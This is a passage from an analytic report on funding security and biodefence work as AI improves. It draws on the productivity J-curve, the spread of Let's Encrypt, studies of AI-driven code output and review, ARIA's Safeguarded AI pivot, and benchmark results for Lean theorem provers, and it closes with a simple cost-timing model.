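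The history of earlier technologies doesn't show how quickly AI will spread. Sceptics have argued that the spread of electricity and the spread of computers have little in common. David himself stressed in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his paper, that the move from one technology to another depends on chance events and earlier choices.

We also can't tell from David's account how much a funder could have gained. Money for early factory redesigns might have brought the gains forward by some years, but the account is about private owners and doesn't compare them with subsidised ones. Factory owners kept most of the benefit of a better layout, so they eventually paid for it themselves, as the byproduct view would predict. A hospital that replaces an insecure device keeps much less of the benefit, because some of the protection goes to other organisations on the same networks.

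### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues developed this pattern into a theory of how productivity is mismeasured. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. One year, ten of them spend all their time reorganising the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers have built something valuable, but the firm's accounts don't record it as an asset. When the new arrangement is ready, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity then jumps, although part of the gain is a return on the earlier, unrecorded work. A graph of the measurement error dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

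The authors work with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. For a single kind of investment, their result is

$g^{*} - g = m\,s\,(g_I - g_K)$

Here g* is true productivity growth and g is measured growth. The unrecorded spending that goes with each dollar of recorded investment is m, and s is recorded investment as a share of output. The last two terms are the growth rates of investment (g_I) and of the accumulated stock of capital (g_K). In an invented economy where m is 3 and s stays at 2%, the error changes like this:

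| Stage | Growth of investment | Growth of the stock | Error in measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with fast spending | 40% | 20% | 1.2 points too low |
| Later, as spending levels off | 2% | 12% | 0.6 points too high |
| Settled | 5% | 5% | None |

To estimate m, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) compare what investors think a company is worth with its recorded assets, and treat the excess as a sign of unrecorded ones. An earlier study that Brynjolfsson co-wrote had found up to $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computers. In the published version of the J-curve paper, the three estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they count the hidden spending around computers and software. The method can overstate complements, because a high share price can also reflect a lack of competitors or too much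 optimism among investors.

The same dip could appear in security work. If a hospital's two technicians spend a month listing every device on its network, they install fewer updates that month. A funder who judged the project by the number of updates might cancel it shortly before the benefits appeared. But a useless project would also produce poor early figures, so the possibility of a J-curve is not enough reason to keep funding one. A better test is whether the complementary work is getting done, which the funder could check here by measuring the share of the hospital's devices now on the list.

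### How encryption spread across the web

Web encryption is a closer precedent for defence than the factory. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, dates from the mid-1990s, and ordinary browsers have long supported it. Yet *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that about 55 to 70% of page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. The team founded the service of that name, so they have an interest in its success, but their figures are unusually detailed.

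A website needs a certificate to use HTTPS. Before Let's Encrypt, a site's owner usually had to buy one, prove control of the site by hand, install the certificate and repeat the process every year or so. The five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. Installation often took an administrator more than an hour, and about one in five renewals lapsed. A 2013 survey found that administrators had correctly configured only 45% of certificates.

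Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, offering free certificates that needed no human work on either side. A program on the website's server requests the certificate, proves that it controls the site, installs the certificate and later renews it. The founders limited each certificate to 90 days, partly to encourage automation, since few people would want to renew by hand every quarter. By January 2019 the service had issued 538 million certificates, and valid certificates covered 155 million domain names. The share of pages loaded over HTTPS had roughly doubled, to between 72 and 95% depending on the platform.

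Running the service cost about $3 million in 2018, not counting donated services, or around two cents for each of those names. This was dedicated funding by the definition used here, because sponsors paid a non-profit to provide something that sales of certificates did not. Commercial sellers showed little sign of providing it themselves. In 2019, after more than three years of competition from the free service, the same five sellers charged as much as before or more.

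Free certificates existed before Let's Encrypt. StartCom had offered them for non-commercial use since 2011, but charged to cancel one, which caused trouble when a serious flaw forced many sites to replace theirs. Aas and colleagues think Let's Encrypt succeeded because it was both free and fully automated. Schneier's *Let's Encrypt Is Making Web Encryption Easier* quotes a separate study of the service's first year that also treats cost and complexity as the main barriers to adoption.

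Let's Encrypt was not the only cause of the rise, though. In September 2019 its certificates secured only 3.7% of the new encrypted connections made by people testing Firefox. Most page loads go to a few popular sites, which used other suppliers. Browser makers and security groups were also promoting encryption, and sometimes requiring it. The figures below cover about 141,000 sites that remained among the million most popular throughout.

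| Date | Sites without encryption | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | 0 |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

The number of sites without encryption fell by 41,780. Even if every site that used Let's Encrypt in 2019 had been unencrypted in 2015, more than 11,000 others must have started encrypting with a different supplier. The number that did so is probably much larger, because many popular sites switched to Let's Encrypt from a rival.

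Let's Encrypt made the most difference to small sites, many of which run on shared hosting, where one company manages the servers for thousands of customers. About 200 hosting companies built it into their systems, so site owners got encryption without having to install anything. One of these companies, Unified Layer, accounted for nearly 34 million names, more than a quarter of all the publicly reachable names with Let's Encrypt certificates. These small sites resemble the neglected machines that a grant must reach to protect people who would otherwise stay exposed.

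Patching software is harder to automate than issuing certificates, because software can check that a server controls a domain name, but a maintainer has to judge whether a patch is right. The Let's Encrypt precedent therefore applies best after a fix exists. Funding a service that adapts approved fixes to older versions, and paying companies that manage other people's machines to install those fixes automatically, would follow the Let's Encrypt model quite closely.

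### What AI has done to software output so far

Programming is a good place to look for the same pattern today, because AI arrived there early and each stage of the work leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

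| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Developers may now put more into each release, so the 30% figure could understate the gain. But across four app stores, new apps became more common, especially in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. It is unclear whether the extra apps are poor or whether people haven't found them yet.

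They explain the shrinking gains by the human work at each stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. In a simplified version with equal weights, which are an assumption made here, the output of a stage is

$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$

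where X is what AI supplies, H is human effort, and both start at 1. (The exponent comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.) Doubling X raises output by 21%. Unlimited X raises it by only 26%. Beyond that point, output grows only as fast as human effort does.

If X stands for reports of software flaws and H for maintainers' hours, the formula gives a reason to pay for more hours when reports are already plentiful. It is a rough guide because Demirer and colleagues measured ordinary development, and their estimate may not apply to security repairs. It also depends on AI being unable to do the human part, which may change.

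*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software firm that let AI do much of its code reviewing. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief announced that AI should double each engineer's output of merged pull requests within a year, and the firm put no limits on spending for AI tools. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

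The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The firm responded mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

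The quality measures barely moved. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. The bottleneck eased within a year without outside money, which favours the byproduct view. However, these measures would miss a security flaw that nobody had noticed yet, and the firm chose to accept that risk for its own product. A volunteer whose library runs on other people's machines may reasonably be more careful.

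Programmers disagree about how far to remove people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents ban human review outright. Others insist that a person must decide what code to merge.

He and colleagues also found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But if the result holds elsewhere, AI will help least with old systems, which are the ones defenders most need to repair.

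### How widely firms have adopted AI

Adoption outside software is slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by one US Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

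That flat 37% could be the dip in a J-curve, with firms spending now on changes that will bring returns later. It could equally mean that many firms have bought tools that don't help them. Only later figures can show which explanation is right.

Even among programmers, heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee much extra output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues found a 180% increase, partly because they measured people who had adopted the newest tools, while the 3.6% is an average over everyone, including people who use AI little or not at all.

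### Where AI differs from electricity

A general AI model can write some of the software it needs to be useful for defence, such as a fuzzing program, a harness, or a version of a patch that fits older code, whereas an electric motor couldn't design the factory it needed. As models get faster at this work, the delay between a model gaining a useful skill and that skill leading to a useful defence should get shorter.

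AI also reaches many users through products they already have. Each factory owner had to buy and install motors, but a browser maker can send a security fix to its users overnight, and a hosting company can protect thousands of customers with one decision. Phones, browsers and well-run cloud services will therefore probably benefit from AI faster than factories benefited from electricity.

However, rapid improvement may sometimes slow adoption. A hospital that reorganises its security around this year's model might have to do so again next year, which is a good reason to wait. The factory owner who expected better motors faced the same choice, but with much more time between generations.

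Hospitals also own equipment that new software can't easily change. Consider a scanner whose maker no longer issues updates. If such machines last 15 years, their ages are evenly spread, and the hospital replaces each one only when it wears out, then only 20% of them will be gone after three years. Half will remain after seven and a half. Suppose a grant paid to retire every machine at 10 years instead. The hospital would replace a third of them at once, and the halfway point would come after two and a half years, five years sooner than without the grant. (The lifetimes are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for routers, pumps and factory controllers.)

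A better model might protect some of these machines before anyone replaces them, for instance by detecting and blocking suspicious traffic. That would reduce the value of the grant, provided the hospital has a network that can do the blocking and someone to set it up.

Biodefence sensors are an even closer parallel to the factories, because better analysis is of little use to a city without sampling equipment, a laboratory, trained staff and a record of earlier samples.

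## Which dedicated spending better general models make obsolete

A funder who pays for a dedicated tool takes a risk, because the next general model may do the same job before the tool is finished. In 2025 that prospect led a British government agency to cancel an £18 million project. A city that buys sampling equipment doesn't take this risk, because it will need the equipment however good AI becomes.

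### Why ARIA changed its plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that would probably not happen without it. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024, aimed to show that AI could do useful work in risky settings, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees of safety. One strand was to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's tools for modelling and proof.

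ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million for that strand. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to its programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*. DevelopmentAid's grants listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), dates the £18 million call to 27 June 2025.

ARIA stopped its selection process before choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, programme director David Dalrymple said he had come to expect ARIA to reject every applicant. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, he said, "because we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". He said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he had predicted, and that results on tests by METR, a non-profit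 that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded expectations.

Progress in frontier models was therefore the stated reason for the cancellation. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, gives the same reason for moving the £18 million. It gives a separate reason for the programme's new focus on protecting society, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should work only through mathematically checked "gatekeepers", but this had become less likely.

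ARIA acted on a forecast, so the cancellation doesn't prove that general models would have done the work in time. ARIA still saw a use for dedicated funding and put the £18 million into an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs, which Dalrymple expected to become more valuable as models got better at using it. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects. Under its continuing call, teams are to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while another team attacks the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

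### Specialised provers against general models

Later results on formal proof suggest that Dalrymple's forecast was reasonable. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check, so AI systems can be compared on it without dispute over whether a proof is right.

In 2025, many of the best systems for writing Lean proofs were models trained specially for that task. *Ax-Prover* (2025), published in October, credits such models with the best results on the standard mathematics benchmarks. *LEAP* (2026) notes that Aristotle, a specialised system, had also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But general models were already catching up. The Ax-Prover system, which gave general models a set of Lean tools, beat the specialised provers on newer datasets, some of which its developers had written.

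The next table shows later results on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American university competition. The results come from two October 2026 papers. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a deliberately simple harness built at Meta. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan et al., 2026) describes EasyProver, a more elaborate harness developed mainly at Amazon.

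| System | Date | Model | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | Trained for Lean | 13.0% |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | Trained for Lean | 50.4% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | Trained for Lean | 87.9% |
| h1 | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model | 89.0% |
| EasyProver | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 99.6% |
| h1 | October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 99.7% |

The systems had different budgets and numbers of attempts, and the two Seed-Prover results cover slightly fewer problems. The general models' training data may also have included some solutions. Even so, a cheap general model matched the best of these specialised provers within about ten months.

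In h1, the model edits a Lean file and sees after each edit whether the proof still compiles. If the checker rejects a proof it submits, the model writes a summary of what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or the money runs out. The harness doesn't tell the model how to plan a proof or divide it into parts.

Many other systems do prescribe a plan, and Moalla and colleagues found that this seldom helped for long. For the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition, an earlier system divided the work among several AI agents according to a hand-designed plan, with a budget of $1,000. GPT-5.2 solved the problem in h1 for $81.52. With Claude Opus 4.7, a prescribed workflow called MerLean proved ten of 23 theorems at the level of PhD exams, and h1 proved nine. With the next version, Opus 4.8, h1 proved 13. MerLean's advantage was therefore smaller than h1's gain from one model release.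 MerLean would probably have improved with the newer model too, so the result doesn't show that h1 is the better system.

The quality of the harness still mattered a lot. h1 and another simple harness, AxProverBase, both ran Gemini 3 Flash on the same 100 problems with a limit of $20 each. h1 solved 69 and AxProverBase 18. Part of the difference came from AxProverBase trying to load a library file that didn't exist, which caused 42.2% of its failed compilations and which h1's set-up makes impossible. Better models seem to remove the need for instructions about how to reason sooner than the need for a reliable connection to the checker.

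### What this means for verified software

Verified software comes with a proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Until recently, AI models could rarely write such proofs. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof tasks drawn from software verification, specialised provers solved 2 to 3% with eight attempts each, and general models solved fewer. EasyProver resolved 597 of the 600, either proving the statement or proving it false.

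A newer general model and an elaborate harness both contributed to that result. EasyProver can run 64 copies of the model at once, and it used more than 300 over a run for some of the hardest proofs. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5 without the harness, so we can't tell how much the model and the harness each contributed.

They then made harder tasks by having AI write small Rust programs and translating them into Lean. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements about these programs, with half an hour per statement.

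Whole software projects are harder still to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write and verify 43 small projects within 90 minutes each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but fully verified only 27 projects. Every agent failed on the same ten projects. Ye and colleagues blame poor organisation, because a large proof needs a shared set of intermediate results and the agents often failed to build one. More time might help, since some agents were still writing proofs at the deadline.

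Writing the specification may be a longer-lasting obstacle. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues from open-source projects. With a correct formal specification, the model resolved 95.1% of them, compared with 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

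If a specification is wrong, a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. While working through a public collection of unsolved problems, h1 found a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have already proved. The person who wrote the Lean version had left out a condition. In security software, a similar omission could let an attacker in despite the proof. Ammann warns in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that specifications for real systems remain hard to get right.

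A funder who wants more verified software should therefore be wary of paying to train a proof-writing model. Specifications for widely used components look like a safer purchase. In DARPA's HACMS programme, about a decade ago, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood testers' attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. Such proofs used to take too much labour for large systems, but general models are now removing much of it. Models may learn to write specifications too, but someone who understands the system still has to confirm that the specification forbids the right things.

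### What survives a change of model

A harness is most likely to stay useful if any model can run in it. Moalla and colleagues ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in the h1 harness. On 100 research-level problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a limit of $25 per problem to solve 66, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many with less than $9. The harness became more useful because the model improved. A tool that only makes up for a model's weakness becomes less useful as models improve. For example, the virus search program helped older models far more than the newest ones.

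Test sets last longer than models but also become obsolete. PutnamBench dates from 2024, and by late 2026 the strongest systems had solved nearly all of it, so it now mainly measures how cheaply they can do so. Its successors may last longer if their makers can renew them. Ganguly and colleagues can generate new tasks by spending more on computing. Ye and colleagues let agents submit formal proofs that a specification in the test is wrong, which exposed several errors human reviewers had missed.

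People can also reuse old benchmarks for new purposes. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real software issues, but around a quarter of the patches that passed its original tests proved faulty. Ma and colleagues kept the issues and replaced the tests with formal specifications. After the AI Cyber Challenge ended, researchers used the flaws that organisers had planted for it to compare patching tools.

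The lifetimes below are rough judgements from a small number of cases.

| Spending | How long it stays useful | What usually ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned models | Months, seldom much more than a year | A general model reaches the same skill |
| Harnesses that prescribe a method or fit one model | One or two model releases | The model no longer needs the method, or its maker withdraws it |
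| Harnesses that accept any model | A year or more | A general product includes an equally good harness |
| Evaluations | About two years, longer with new tasks | Models solve nearly everything or have seen the answers |
| Datasets | Many years, if nobody can collect the data again | Someone collects or generates better data |
| Trained people | Much of a career, with retraining | Models take over the judgement as well as the routine work |
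| Sensors | Until they wear out | Nobody pays to run them |
| Repair labour | As long as the repaired software stays in use | The owner replaces the software |

Spending on people's time is less likely to become obsolete than its cost might suggest. A maintainer's repair remains after the work is done. A funder can also ask the same person to use a better model next year, whereas a tuned model stays as it is unless somebody pays to tune its successor.

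### A simple model of timing

The value of a project depends on how long it keeps its advantage. Let P be the month when the project delivers a defence, G the month when its advantage ends, H the harm it avoids each month in between, and C its cost. Then

$V = H \max(0,\; G - P) - C$

If a general model arrives before the project delivers, the project has no benefit and the funder loses the whole cost. The figures below are invented, though the $5 million for the tuned model is roughly the size of one of ARIA's cybersecurity awards. The sensor network costs $6 million a year for five years, of which about $3.9 million pays for laboratory work and sequencing at 27 sites, at the lower of the two sequencing depths priced earlier.

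| | Tuned model | Harness for one model | Harness for any model | Sensor network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million | $30 million |
| Project delivers (P) | Month 12 | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 12 |
| Advantage ends (G) | Month 15 | Month 6 | Month 15 | Month 60 |
| Harm avoided per month (H) | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.83 million |
| Months of advantage | 3 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
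| Value (V) | −$2 million | −$0.5 million | +$4 million | +$10 million |

The tuned model's value depends mostly on when the next general model matches it. The project would break even if that happened in month 17 instead of month 15, or if the harm avoided were two-thirds greater.

The important assumption about the harness is whether it works with new models. A version tied to one model loses money because the company replaces that model in month 6. A version that works with new models costs the same and remains useful until month 15, when a general product is assumed to catch up.

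General models don't replace the sensors, so the sensors' advantage lasts until the funding ends. Their value depends on the harm they prevent. The estimate here assumes a 1% chance each year of a new pandemic that the network would detect early, and a warning worth $1 billion. At a 0.75% chance the network breaks even, and at 0.5% it loses $10 million. Nobody knows this chance precisely, so the sensors may not be worth their cost.

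A tool that beats every general model may also prevent almost no harm. For example, finding more software flaws sooner protects few people where maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

Nobody knows G in advance either. Suppose the general model is equally likely to match the tuned model in month 6, 12, 18 or 24, which still averages month 15. The project's advantage is then 0, 0, 6 or 12 months, or 4.5 on average, and its expected loss falls from $2 million to $0.5 million. Uncertainty about G raises the expected benefit because a late match adds months of protection, while an early one can't push the benefit below zero.

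Paying in stages also helps, turning the expected loss into an expected gain of about $0.1 million. A funder that spends evenly and stops if the general model arrives in month 6 saves $2.5 million in one case out of four, or about $0.6 million on average. ARIA limited its loss in the same way by paying for proposals before committing the £18 million.

The formula undervalues data and tools that AI companies use in training. Dalrymple hoped that companies would train their models on ARIA's toolkit. If they did, the project would help a general model gain the skill sooner, but the formula would count that model as competition. The project's value should instead be measured by how many months sooner the general model gained the skill.

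### When a short lead is worth buying

The formula also treats every month as equally dangerous, but Forethought argues for small speed-ups on the grounds that some months are more dangerous than others. Suppose the tuned model's three-month lead falls just after attackers get a strong open-weight model, when many systems are still unrepaired. If the harm avoided rises from $1 million to $4 million a month, the project gains $7 million instead of losing $2 million, even though the general model arrives on the same date.

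A funder would have to predict those three months about a year ahead, because the tuned model takes that long to build. Several frontier models in a row surprised even Dalrymple, who follows AI closely. A project timed for a particular period could easily finish after the danger had passed or the general model had arrived.

A harness that works with any model is a better preparation than a tuned model if nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Its owners can build it now and run the best available model in it when attacks increase. Trained staff can also use the best model available then, and a reserve of money for computing would let them scan and repair much more code during the worst months. Tuning a model still makes sense if the danger is close and a team can finish the work in weeks.
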